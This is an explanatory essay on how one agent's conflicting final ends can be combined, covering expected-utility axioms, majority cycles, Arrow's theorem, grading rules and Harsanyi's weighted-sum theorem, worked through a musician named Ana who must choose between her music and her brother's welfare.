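# Combining one agent's conflicting final ends: Harsanyi's theorem, bargaining solutions and the choice between them

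## What does it mean to treat one agent's ends as a committee?

An agent can want several things for their own sake and be unable to have all of them in full. Decision theory, the study of how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices should fit together, usually assumes that the agent already has a single set of preferences. The problem of conflicting ends is how to turn several separate wants into such a set, or at least into a single choice.

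One approach, borrowed from the theory of group decisions, treats each want as a member of a committee and seeks a rule for turning the members' preferences into one decision. Two families of rule have received the most attention. The weighted-sum rule multiplies each member's score for an option by a fixed weight, adds the results and selects the option with the highest total. Its best-known support is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Bargaining solutions, which began with the mathematician John Nash in 1950, select a compromise that takes into account what each member would get if the committee failed to agree. The two families can select different options for the same person. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether rationality determines a single rule and set of weights, or whether the goal an agent ends up with is partly arbitrary.

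### Ana's two ends

Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, illustrates the main kinds of end with a two-mile run. If someone runs to be healthy, running is an instrumental end. If she wants aerobic exercise, running is what Schmidtz calls a constitutive end, because it is the exercise and not quite a means to it. If she runs just to be out running, the run is a final end, something she wants for its own sake. An activity can be both a final and an instrumental end at the same time.

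A person who runs and swims for her health can resolve a conflict between these two instrumental ends by asking which does her more good. She can't resolve a conflict between two final ends this way, because she wants neither for the sake of anything further. Schmidtz does think that people can choose final ends rationally. His character Kate, as a teenager, wants to settle on some career, picks surgery, and comes to pursue it for its own sake. That may explain why an end has a seat on the committee, but not how much its vote should count.

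Ana, an invented musician, has two final ends: her music and her brother's welfare. She can stay home (0, 50), divide her time (40, 40) or move away (100, 0), where the first number in each pair is for her music and the second is for her brother's welfare. She can also let chance decide, for example by tossing a coin between staying and moving. We can't sensibly add or compare the two numbers in a pair without knowing what they measure.

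### Where the numbers come from

In decision theory a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what a preference between lotteries must be like before numbers can represent it. Their conditions, or axioms, appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) in roughly this form:

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent finds the first at least as good as the second, or the second at least as good as the first.
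2. Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this preference survives when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery C.

Much of what follows depends on independence, which Ana's case can illustrate. Thinking of music alone, she prefers dividing her time to staying home. Suppose she can choose between two coin tosses. In both, tails means moving away, but heads means dividing her time in the first and staying home in the second. Independence requires her, still thinking of music alone, to prefer the first toss, because the two differ only in what happens on heads.

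Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies all four axioms exactly when some utility function represents it. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and it represents the agent's preference if the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

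Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, illustrate such a scale with fruit. Bananas are at the top and coconuts at the bottom. The utility of a strawberry is the chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise, that the eater finds exactly as good as a strawberry for certain. Ana's music scale works the same way, with staying home at 0 and moving away at 100. Dividing her time is exactly as good for her music as a 40 per cent chance of moving away, with staying home otherwise, so it gets 40. Her brother's scale runs from 0 for moving away to 50 for staying home. Dividing her time is as good for him as an 80 per cent chance that she stays, so it gets four-fifths of 50, which is also 40. The two 40s in the pair (40, 40) therefore represent different facts, since one is two-fifths of the way up its scale and the other is four-fifths of the way up.

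The preferences don't determine the endpoints of the scale. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok as good as a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok is 3/4. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok is 4. Both scales represent the same preferences. In general, multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change the preferences it represents. The scale for Ana's brother could just as well give 7 to staying home, 5 to dividing her time and −3 to moving away. Such changes preserve the ratios between differences, so dividing her time is still four-fifths of the way from moving away to staying home.

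So a utility function has no natural zero or unit, which is why 100 units of music and 50 units of her brother's welfare are not yet comparable. Two travellers can share every preference over holidays and lotteries even if one would love Cardiff and the other would find it only the least bad option. Likewise, the pairs give no meaning to the claim that moving away would do more for Ana's music than staying would do for her brother. If she feels sure that one of these benefits matters more, she knows something that the two scales leave out, and anyone who wants to use it has to add it as a further assumption.

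### What kind of demand the axioms make

Philosophers distinguish structural from substantive rationality. Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's attitudes. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is structurally irrational, whatever A, B and C are. Substantive rationality is responsiveness to the reasons there are, which may count for or against particular ends. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), a man who stakes his life savings on a horse race may have coherent attitudes and still be substantively irrational, because there are strong reasons against the bet.

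The axioms are requirements of structural rationality, if they are requirements at all. Worsnip, in *Immorality and Irrationality*, lists transitive preferences alongside consistent beliefs as a standard case of coherence, and an agent could satisfy all four axioms while caring only about something trivial. Transitivity has the best-known defence, the money pump argument, in which an agent with cyclical preferences accepts a series of trades that each look fine to her and ends up with what she started with, minus some money. The case for completeness is weaker. Many philosophers think that rationality governs the judgements an agent actually makes but does not require her to have one about every pair of options. Most decision theorists ask only that she could fill the gaps without becoming incoherent.

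The economist Maurice Allais posed the standing challenge to independence. *Conflict and Social Agency* (Levi 1982) sets out a version in which an urn holds one red ball, 89 white and ten blue. You can take a million dollars whatever colour is drawn, or a gamble that pays nothing on red, a million on white and five million on blue. Many sensible people take the sure million. Now change the payoffs so that white always pays nothing. You can have a million on red or blue, or five million on blue alone, and many of the same people choose the chance of five million. But within each choice, white pays the same whichever option you take, so by independence it should not affect your preference, and if you ignore white the two choices are identical. Either these people are making a mistake or independence is too strong a requirement.

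### The feasible set

Ana can choose any of her three options or a lottery over them. Her feasible set contains every combination of expected utilities that these choices can produce. On a graph with music on the horizontal axis and her brother's welfare on the vertical axis, the three options are the corners of a triangle, and the lotteries fill in its edges and interior.

| Choice | Music | Brother's welfare | On the Pareto frontier? |
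|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 0 | 50 | Yes |
| Divide her time | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| Move away | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| 60% stay home, 40% move away | 40 | 30 | No |
| 50% divide her time, 50% move away | 70 | 20 | Yes |

A Pareto improvement is a change that serves at least one end better and none worse. Ana makes one if she divides her time instead of using the 60–40 lottery, because music stays at 40 and her brother's welfare rises from 30 to 40. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible points that allow no Pareto improvement. Ana's is a bent line from (0, 50) through (40, 40) to (100, 0). Along the upper stretch she gains four units of music for each unit of her brother's welfare she gives up, but along the lower stretch she gains only one and a half. Changing the units would change those rates but would not remove the bend.

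All three of her original options lie on the frontier, so the advice not to waste anything rules out none of them.

*A fungibility theorem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the same construction to a whole life. It represents a person's values as separate functions, each of which gives an expected score to any policy she might follow. It points out that choosing at random between two policies is itself a policy, which makes the feasible set convex, meaning that the set contains the straight line between any two of its points. This assumes that the person can commit to the result of the random choice. If Ana tosses the coin and then tosses it again because she dislikes the result, the points between her options are not available to her.

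### What the committee model assumes

The model gives each end a subagent, an imagined committee member that cares only about that end. Each subagent has a complete preference over all the lotteries, and in the standard version this preference also satisfies the other three axioms, so each subagent has a utility function. Only the whole agent acts. Ana has one body and one set of options, so the music subagent cannot rehearse while the other looks after her brother, and whatever she does applies to both ends.

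A single end may not supply a complete preference over lotteries. For example, "my brother's welfare" may not settle whether a risky cure is better than a dependable treatment that half works. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable on his behalf, and the end alone may not determine that. Binder (2019), in *Plural Identities and Preference Formation*, uses a more cautious version of the committee model, in which each part of a person's identity may leave some options unranked because they cannot readily be compared or are irrelevant to that part. Her version fits many people better, but it does not provide the utility functions that weighted sums and bargaining solutions need.

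Treating an agent's ends as a committee doesn't require believing that minds contain several agents, just as an engineer can call a bridge design a compromise between cost and strength without treating either as an agent. Philosophers disagree about whether people literally have multiple selves. *Personhood and the “multiple self” view* finds the case that David Velleman and Stanley Klein make for multiple selves insufficient. Roelofs, in *You are both one self and many selves*, takes a middle position, in which many personas conflict within a single unified substrate. Ana's problem is the same whichever of them is right. The committee model becomes risky only when an argument relies on something that committee members have and ends lack, such as the power to walk out.

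### Levi, Elster and unresolved conflict

Levi notes that the comparison between a person and a group is at least as old as Plato's *Republic*. He takes it seriously because he thinks the same standards of rational choice should apply to anything we can sensibly credit with beliefs, values and choices, whether a person, an automaton or a society. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in his work on combining citizens' rankings, required society to arrive at one overall ranking before it chose, and most theorists require the same of a single person. Levi uses the comparison to argue that both requirements are wrong, and that a rational agent may have to act before she has resolved the conflict among her values.

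Levi applies this to Allais's urn. Expected utility favours the sure million only if the step from nothing to one million is worth more than ten times as much as the step from one million to five. A person may have no settled view about that. Expected utility then does not settle the choice, and the chooser can compare worst cases instead, which favours the sure million. When both gambles could pay nothing, the next-worst payoff decides, and five million beats one. On this account the chooser never preferred one gamble to the other all things considered, so the pattern of choices does not violate independence. Levi treats Jean-Paul Sartre's student the same way. The student, torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, can join up without believing that this is for the best.

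Ana could follow Levi and move away while regarding the conflict as unresolved. She would then not have to call the result her overall preference, which frees her from the demand for one ranking. But she would still need a fallback to decide between music and her brother, and that fallback is itself a rule for the committee.

The idea reached a wider audience with Elster (1986), *The Multiple Self*, a collection by philosophers, psychologists and economists on whether the self is a unity and whether tools made for conflicts between people can help with conflicts within one person. In it, Thomas Schelling wrote about the mind as a consuming organ, and Donald Davidson about deception and division. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause used Goethe's Faust as their example and applied Arrow's theorem to an individual decision-maker instead of a society. Levi's *Hard Choices* came out the same year,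 and Binder counts it among the classics on choice under unresolved conflict. Her own question is closer to Steedman and Krause's. She asks when a person can combine the rankings that belong to different parts of their identity into one transitive, all-things-considered preference, without using lotteries or utilities.

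## Can ends that only rank the options be combined?

Ana's numbers contain more information than many people have about their own ends. Someone may know that moving away is better for her music than dividing her time, but not know which lottery would be exactly as good as dividing her time. In that case, her ends only rank the options.

Rankings alone don't decide between Ana's options. Moving away is best for her music, followed by dividing her time and then staying home, and the order is reversed for her brother's welfare. If she gives an option three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third, all three options get four points. The rankings also don't show how good dividing her time is. They would be the same if it were worth (1, 1) instead of (40, 40), although a coin toss between staying and moving, worth (50, 25), would then serve both ends far better.

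### A majority of ends can go round in a circle

A third end might break the deadlock. Music and her brother's welfare rank every pair of Ana's original options in opposite orders, so a majority of the three ends would always match the third end's ranking. In other cases a third end creates a new problem. Suppose that Ana also values her friendships for their own sake and has to choose between jobs in three towns.

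| | Music | Brother's welfare | Friendships |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Leeds | York | Hull |
| Second | York | Hull | Leeds |
| Third | Hull | Leeds | York |

Leeds ranks above York on music and friendships, York ranks above Hull on music and Ana's brother's welfare, and Hull ranks above Leeds on her brother's welfare and friendships. Each end ranks the towns transitively, but the majority preference is a cycle, so whichever town Ana picks, another ranks higher on two of her three ends. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern among voters in 1785.

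If Ana compares two towns, drops the loser and compares the winner with the third, the order of comparison decides the result, because the town she leaves until last always wins. If she starts with Leeds and York, she ends up in Hull, and if she starts with Hull and Leeds, she ends up in York.

Requiring a larger majority doesn't remove the problem. In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, Bar-Hillel and Margalit consider options compared on twelve equally important dimensions. With twelve options, a rule that always prefers whichever of two options is ahead on at least eleven dimensions can still produce a cycle, even though it is very tempting to call that option the better one.

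### May's marriage candidates

The mathematician Kenneth May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that real people's preferences go round in this way when they rest on several criteria. In his experiment, 62 college students chose between three hypothetical marriage partners:

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
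| B | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

The three qualities rank the candidates in the same pattern as Ana's ends rank the towns. Seventeen students, or 27 per cent, made circular choices. Bar-Hillel and Margalit report that all 17 preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, as they would if they chose the candidate who was better on more of the qualities. If carelessness had produced the cycles, a few would probably have run the other way, so May had some reason to conclude that these students were following majority rule.

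He also drew a much broader conclusion, that utility theory can't represent people's preferences even approximately in many economic situations. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because it was informal, the choices were hypothetical, and the other 45 students ranked the candidates transitively. Of those, 21 ranked them from most to least intelligent, as if the other two qualities didn't matter. The rest may have traded one quality off against another. Bar-Hillel and Margalit think that people can make such trade-offs, and are more likely to when they notice a cycle in their preferences and want to get out of it.

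Some theorists deny that an agent needs to get out of such a cycle. In *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, Nurmi compares three universities by their publications, teaching and external impact, and gets a cycle of the same form. He argues that the reasons for preferring A to B may differ from the reasons for preferring B to C, so nothing follows about A and C. This may excuse the cyclic preferences, but it doesn't help a student with offers from all three universities choose one.

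### Arrow's conditions, with ends as the voters

Majority rule is only one way to combine rankings. Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other rule would do better, and he approached the question by listing conditions that an acceptable rule should meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five. With ends in place of voters, they are:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings by the ends.
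2. Overall ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking of the options, perhaps with ties.
3. Weak Pareto: if every end ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no end that gets its way on every pair of options it doesn't rank equally, whatever the other ends favour.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall ranking of two options depends only on how each end ranks those two.

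The last of these differs from the condition of the same name in bargaining theory and from the independence axiom for lotteries. "The pairwise condition" is a less confusing label.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority rule can fail to produce an overall ordering. Ana could let music decide and consult her other ends only to break ties, but that makes music a dictator. A points system violates the pairwise condition. Suppose three ends rank four options, with points running from four for first place down to one for last. One end ranks them A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If B drops to last place in the first end's ranking, every end still ranks A and B against each other as before, but B's total falls to 9 and A wins.

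Ana can still move to York. The theorem rules out a general procedure that would combine her ends acceptably however they ranked the options. How much this should trouble her depends on whether she needs such a procedure.

### Does the theorem apply within one person?

May thought that it did, and that we should expect intransitive preferences whenever a person's criteria conflict. The philosopher Susan Hurley replied in 1985 that the conditions are no longer justified when the "voters" are values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of her argument is that a voter could have ranked the same candidates differently, but a moral criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way. The same seems true of many final ends. If Leeds has a better orchestra than Hull, Ana's musical end ranks Leeds higher. It could rank Hull higher only if the facts about the towns were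 different, and then she would be choosing between different options. What she should do overall depends on the reasons she actually has, so a rule for weighing them doesn't have to cover every imaginable set of rankings.

This is a good but incomplete objection to unrestricted domain. Arrow wanted his rule to cover many sets of rankings because people choose a voting procedure before they know how everyone will vote. Ana may likewise want to settle how she will decide before she knows what each town is like. Another reason, given by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, is that justifying a procedure involves asking what it would have chosen in other circumstances. Both are reasons for a rule to handle some variety of rankings, but not rankings that could never arise.

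Other impossibility theorems need only the actual rankings. Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved such results in 1976 by replacing the pairwise condition with neutrality, which requires the overall ranking to treat two pairs of options alike if the ends line up in the same way on both. Suppose Ana can spend an hour practising or phone her brother. Music favours practising and his welfare favours the call, just as music favours moving away and his welfare favours staying home. By neutrality, if she ranks the call above practising, she must also rank staying home above moving away. Few people would accept that, since the move matters far more to her music than an hour's practice does. But anyone who rejects neutrality for this reason is already relying on how strongly the ends favour the options, as well as on how they rank them.

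Even if Hurley's reply is right, it only removes one argument that a person's values are incoherent. It doesn't show that they fit together into a transitive ranking. Edmundson makes this point in *Pluralism, Intransitivity, Incoherence* (2009), and argues that we have no good reason to be confident that values, understood as real features of the world, are transitive.

Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, questions the contrast between people and groups more directly, arguing that individual choice can be as troubled as collective choice. Philosophers and social scientists often assume that an individual's choices accurately reflect what she values. If they do, and if they also satisfy the axioms of expected utility, an observer can measure her values from her choices. But in the example of the three towns, if Ana moves to York only because she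 left it until last, the move is poor evidence that she values York most. A committee's vote is poor evidence of its members' values for the same reason when the chair has fixed the order of business.

Another response is to identify sets of rankings that don't produce cycles. In Ana's cycle, each town comes first for one end, second for another and third for the remaining one. The economist Amartya Sen showed that majority rule can't produce a cycle if, among any three options, there is one that the voters agree is not best, or not worst, or not in the middle. Ana's original options meet this condition whatever her third end is, because her first two ends both put dividing her time in the middle.

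*Plural identities and preference formation* (Binder 2014), the article behind the chapter on partly incomplete rankings, extends this approach to identities that leave some options unranked. Binder finds that under conditions close to Arrow's, one identity dictates the overall preference so completely that the person must leave unranked any options it leaves unranked, however her other identities rank them. If decision-making power is spread more evenly among the identities, the overall preference may contain cycles. The person can form a transitive overall preference if her identities meet a condition of minimal consistency that Binder calls value overlap and modelled on one of Sen's.

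People whose ends meet Binder's condition escape the problem, but the condition gives no guidance to those whose ends don't overlap. They can't adopt it as a policy, because they don't choose how their ends rank the options.

### Adding strengths to the ranks

A different way out keeps the awkward rankings and adds information to them. The smallest useful addition is a grade. Suppose Ana marks each town for each end, using five grades from "excellent" to "terrible":

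| | Music | Brother's welfare | Friendships | Middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | Excellent | Terrible | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| York | Good | Excellent | Poor | Good |
| Hull | Acceptable | Poor | Good | Acceptable |

The rankings are the same as before, but if she orders the towns by their middle grades, York comes first and Leeds and Hull tie for second. With an odd number of voters, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are applied to grades instead of rankings. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a more refined version for elections, insist that voters must share a common language of grades. If people have very different thresholds for calling something good, a result similar to Arrow's applies again. Ana does all the grading herself, but she still has to decide how good a town must be for her brother before it counts as equal to a "good" town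 for her music, and her ends don't determine that.

In 1970 Sen replaced Arrow's rankings with utility functions, and found that measuring the strength of each individual's preferences doesn't avoid an impossibility unless those strengths can be compared between individuals. If Ana adds the two numbers in each of her original pairs, moving away wins with 100, against 80 for dividing her time and 50 for staying home. If she doubles the numbers on her brother's scale, which doesn't change the preferences it represents, dividing her time wins with 120, against 100 for each of the others. A rule that must give the same answer before and after the doubling can't use these totals. Once the rate of exchange between the two scales is fixed, a rule can add the scores and satisfy Arrow's other requirements.

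### Can ends supply that information?

Philosophers of science have debated almost the same question, with the criteria for a good theory in the role of voters. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five criteria: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He claimed that there is no algorithm for choosing between theories, meaning that there are many acceptable algorithms and no neutral way to pick among them. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, pointed out that if the criteria only rank the theories, there may be no acceptable algorithm at all, because of Arrow's theorem. A person with several ends could likewise have too many reasonable ways of combining them, or none.

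Okasha preferred Sen's escape from Arrow's theorem, which is to use more information than rankings. Two existing methods of choosing between theories use much more. Statisticians can measure how well each model fits the data and count its adjustable parameters, then combine the two numbers with a standard formula. Bayesians multiply a theory's prior probability by the probability of the evidence given that theory.

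Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, thought the threat failed at an earlier point, for a reason like Hurley's. New data can change which theory fits best, but not which is simpler. He built a small model with seven theories and two criteria, fit and simplicity. Unrestricted domain would require a rule for this model to handle more than 2.2 billion combinations of rankings, though at most 511 can occur. But Morreau also proved a variant of Arrow's theorem that needs only a "rich" domain, in which the criteria rank different sets of theories in sufficiently varied ways, and his own model contains one. If someone faces many different choices over a lifetime, her ends might well rank her options in ways that vary this much.

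In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), Okasha conceded that he had overlooked Morreau's point about fixed criteria, but denied that it settled the matter, because much smaller domains than Arrow's can still produce an impossibility. The economist John Weymark worked out part of the answer for him. With two criteria, one of them fixed, and no ties, there is a rule that meets the remaining conditions, but any three theories include at least one pair on which a single criterion always decides. This is weaker than dictatorship over every pair, but it still falls well short of the balancing of considerations that people hope for.

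In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Stegenga (2015) accepted that Arrow's theorem threatens the choice between scientific theories, but doubted that scientists can escape it by using more information than rankings. Counting parameters can measure the simplicity of statistical models, but biologists in the 1940s who argued over whether genes were made of protein or DNA had no parameters to count. Lavoisier's theory of oxygen may have been more fruitful than the phlogiston theory, but it makes no sense to ask whether that gap was larger than the gap in fruitfulness between Aristotle's theory of motion and that of the medieval scholar Nicole Oresme. Stegenga also argued that even where two criteria both have numbers, nothing makes a unit of one comparable with a unit of the other.

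He also noticed that theory choice, unlike an election, has no principled list of voters. Philosophers disagree about which virtues matter, and a virtue such as simplicity may divide into several. Ana's result can also change just because she counts her ends differently. If she counts performing and composing as separate ends, and both rank the towns as music did, Leeds beats York by three to one, York beats Hull by three to one, and Leeds ties with Hull. The cycle is gone, and Leeds is the only unbeaten town.

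Ana has less trouble with measurement than Stegenga's scientists. An end that ranks lotteries in line with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms already includes strengths, because its ranking of lotteries shows how far up its scale each option lies. Stegenga's complaint about missing numbers therefore applies only to ends too vague to rank lotteries. Ana still faces his complaint about comparability in full, since the lotteries that placed dividing her time on each end's scale never compared one end with the other.

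Okasha proposed an answer that doesn't require a shared unit. If each criterion has a natural zero and no negative scores, a percentage gain on one is comparable with a percentage loss on another. A rule can then multiply the scores, because doubling every score on one scale doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged. But a utility function has no natural zero, so Ana could use this method only if something outside her two scales fixed their zero points.

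## What does Harsanyi's theorem prove about an agent with several ends?

A rule that adds scores needs a rate for converting between their units but, unlike Okasha's rule of multiplying them, doesn't need a natural zero. The main argument for adding is Harsanyi's theorem. Its central premise is that a person should be indifferent between two lotteries whenever they are equally good with respect to each of her ends.

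### The theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, wrote about a society and its members. With an agent in place of the society and her ends in place of the members, his premises are:

1. Each end's preference over lotteries satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. The agent's overall preference over the same lotteries satisfies them too.
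3. Pareto indifference: if every end is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent.

It follows that the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the ends' utilities, plus a constant. For Ana,

U = a × (music) + b × (brother's welfare) + c,

where a, b and c stay the same whatever the option. The constant c adds the same amount to every option, so it never affects her choice.

Pareto indifference doesn't constrain Ana's preferences when she has only her three original options, because no two different lotteries over them produce the same pair of numbers. But suppose she could also live at home and commute to a distant orchestra, and that this is worth (50, 25). A coin toss between staying home and moving away is also worth (50, 25). Commuting and the toss serve each end equally well, so Pareto indifference requires Ana to be indifferent between them. If she prefers to commute because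 she hates leaving her life to chance, either she violates Pareto indifference or she has another end, such as peace of mind, that is missing from the list.

### Why the rule has to be a sum

The proof has two steps, which d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, keep separate.

The first step shows that Ana's overall utility for a lottery depends only on two numbers, its expected utility for her music and its expected utility for her brother's welfare. If two lotteries match on both numbers, they are equally good for each end. By Pareto indifference Ana is then indifferent between them, so they have the same overall utility.

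The second step shows that the dependence is linear. If a fair coin decides between any two lotteries, each end's utility for the toss is halfway between its utilities for the two lotteries, because these are expected utilities. Ana's overall preference satisfies the same axioms, so her overall utility for the toss is also halfway between. The same reasoning applies to any other mixing proportion. Overall utility therefore changes at a constant rate along every straight line in the feasible set. If we plot it as a height above the graph of Ana's options, it forms a flat surface, whose equation is a weighted sum of the ends' utilities plus a constant.

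Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the sum from a comparison between two gambles, which makes it easier to see what the premises commit Ana to. Imagine two more outcomes, one in which both ends do as well as they can, (100, 50), and one in which both do as badly as they can, (0, 0). In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both ends succeed or both fail. In the other, the toss decides which end succeeds while the other fails. Each end has an even chance of success in both gambles, so each end is indifferent, and Ana must be too. It follows that

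U(both succeed) + U(both fail) = U(only music succeeds) + U(only her brother's welfare succeeds).

If we set the utility of achieving neither end at zero, the utility of achieving both is the sum of the utilities of achieving each one alone, so there is no bonus for achieving both and no extra penalty for achieving neither.

A reasonable person might reject this, because she may value the second gamble's guarantee that something she cares about will go well. Harsanyi's defender can reply that avoiding complete failure is then a further final end and should be counted with the others. The two gambles aren't equally good for that end, so Ana can prefer the second without violating Pareto indifference. But if we may add an end whenever a preference doesn't fit, no preference can violate the premise, so the theorem constrains an agent's preferences only if we settle the list of ends first.

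Hänni's proof in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (2023) shows the same difficulty. If an agent's utility were not a combination of her ends' utilities and a constant, it would have some component left over. A slight shift in the probabilities could then change that component while leaving every end's expected utility the same. The agent would care about this shift even though it made no difference to any of her ends, contrary to the premise. The possible applications Hänni lists include a person deciding on behalf of her future selves and a person trying to act on several virtues. But he suspects that a human mind may have preferences that it doesn't hold on behalf of any of its parts, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to it.

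### When are the weights positive and unique?

Pareto indifference alone allows some perverse agents. Ana would satisfy all three premises if she wanted both her music and her brother's welfare to go as badly as possible, since she would still be indifferent whenever both ends were. Stronger conditions exclude this. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets out what each one adds:

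| Condition | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference only | They may be positive, zero or negative |
| If every end finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the agent | None needs to be negative |
| Strong Pareto: in addition, if some end finds it better, so does the agent | All can be positive |
| Independent prospects: for each end, there are two lotteries between which only that end has a preference | They are unique, apart from multiplying them all by the same positive number |

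Harsanyi used the indifference version in 1955, but suggested in a footnote that one could add a stronger one.

Ana's ends meet the last condition. Dividing her time gives (40, 40) and the 60–40 lottery between staying and moving gives (40, 30), so the two differ only in her brother's welfare. A lottery with an 80 per cent chance of staying and a 20 per cent chance of moving gives (20, 40), so it differs from dividing her time only in her music. If Ana has a coherent overall preference, it therefore determines the ratio between her two weights.

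The weights are not unique when one end duplicates others. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) gives an example in which one person's utility is always the sum of two other people's. Suppose Ana listed a third end whose utility was always the sum of the utilities of her music and her brother's welfare. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 would give every option the same total as weights of 2, 2 and 0, or 3, 3 and −1. Her preferences would satisfy strong Pareto, but they would not determine how much the third end counted, or even whether its weight was positive.

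### Three choices, one theorem

Only the ratio of the weights matters, so we can give music a weight of 1 and her brother's welfare a weight of r, where r is the worth of one unit of his welfare in units of music. The totals are then 50r for staying home, 40 + 40r for dividing her time, and 100 for moving away.

Dividing her time beats moving away when 40r is more than 60, which means r is above 1.5. Staying home beats dividing her time when 10r is more than 40, which means r is above 4. Ana therefore moves away if r is below 1.5, divides her time if it is between 1.5 and 4, and stays home if it is above 4.

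| r | Stay home | Divide her time | Move away | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 80 | 100 | Move away |
| 2 | 100 | 120 | 100 | Divide her time |
| 5 | 250 | 240 | 100 | Stay home |

The two thresholds are the rates at which she can trade one end for the other along the two segments of her Pareto frontier. When r is 1.5, moving away ties with dividing her time, and so does every lottery between the two. Under a weighted sum, a lottery can tie with the best certain option but cannot beat it.

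The thresholds also depend on the units. If Ana doubles the numbers on her brother's scale, each unit represents half as much welfare, so r halves and the thresholds become 0.75 and 2.

Harsanyi's theorem allows all three choices. With strong Pareto added, it requires r to be positive but doesn't give its value. It also doesn't help Ana form an overall preference, because it assumes that she already has one. Suppose she finds staying home exactly as good as a lottery with a five-sixths chance of dividing her time and a one-sixth chance of moving away. The lottery is 50 units better than staying home for her music and 16⅔ units worse for her brother. Since she is indifferent, these differences must cancel out, so r must be 3. An observer who knows this preference can work out r, but if Ana doesn't know what she prefers, she has to get r from somewhere else.

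### What if the agent is not yet coherent?

People torn between their ends may have no coherent overall preference, so the second premise excludes many of the people who most need a rule. *A fungibility theorem* points out that if someone has circular preferences, any utility function she adopts will go against at least one of them. She may reasonably ask why she should adopt a utility function at all.

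In the essay, Stiennon answers with a variant of the theorem, crediting it to Stuart Armstrong. A policy here specifies what a person will do after anything she might observe during the rest of her life. Any Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of her values' expected scores, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. This variant drops the second premise, so the person's overall preferences may be circular, or she may have none.

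The proof relies on a separating line, which Ana's graph can illustrate. The point (40, 40) is on her Pareto frontier. Any point above and to the right of it would be better for both ends, so none is feasible. These better points form a convex region, and so do the feasible points, because Ana can use lotteries. A straight line can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap. Here the line has to pass through (40, 40), where the regions meet. It can't slope upwards, because it would then cut through the region of better points, so it must slope downwards or be level or vertical. For some non-negative weights, all points on such a line have the same weighted total, and only points beyond it have a higher one. No feasible point lies beyond the line, so (40, 40) has the highest feasible total. With three ends, a plane replaces the line.

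At a corner of the frontier, the line can have a range of slopes, so a range of values of r selects dividing her time. In the middle of an edge, only one slope is possible. At (70, 20), for example, r must be 1.5.

This argument depends on the lotteries. Suppose dividing her time were worth only (40, 20) and Ana couldn't randomise. None of her three options would be a Pareto improvement on another, but no weights would make dividing her time the best, because r would have to be above 3 for it to beat moving away and below 1⅓ for it to beat staying home. If she can randomise, the 60–40 lottery gives (40, 30), which is a Pareto improvement on dividing her time, so the case is no longer a counterexample.

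The variant gives an incoherent person a reason to adopt a weighted sum, because some weighted sum will serve her values at least as well as what she does now. But not all weights will do this. Suppose Ana's habits leave her with the equivalent of the 60–40 lottery, (40, 30). If she adopts a value of 2 for r, she divides her time, and her brother gains ten units without any loss to her music. If she adopts 5, she stays home and her music falls from 40 to 0, so her concern for music gives her no reason to accept the change.

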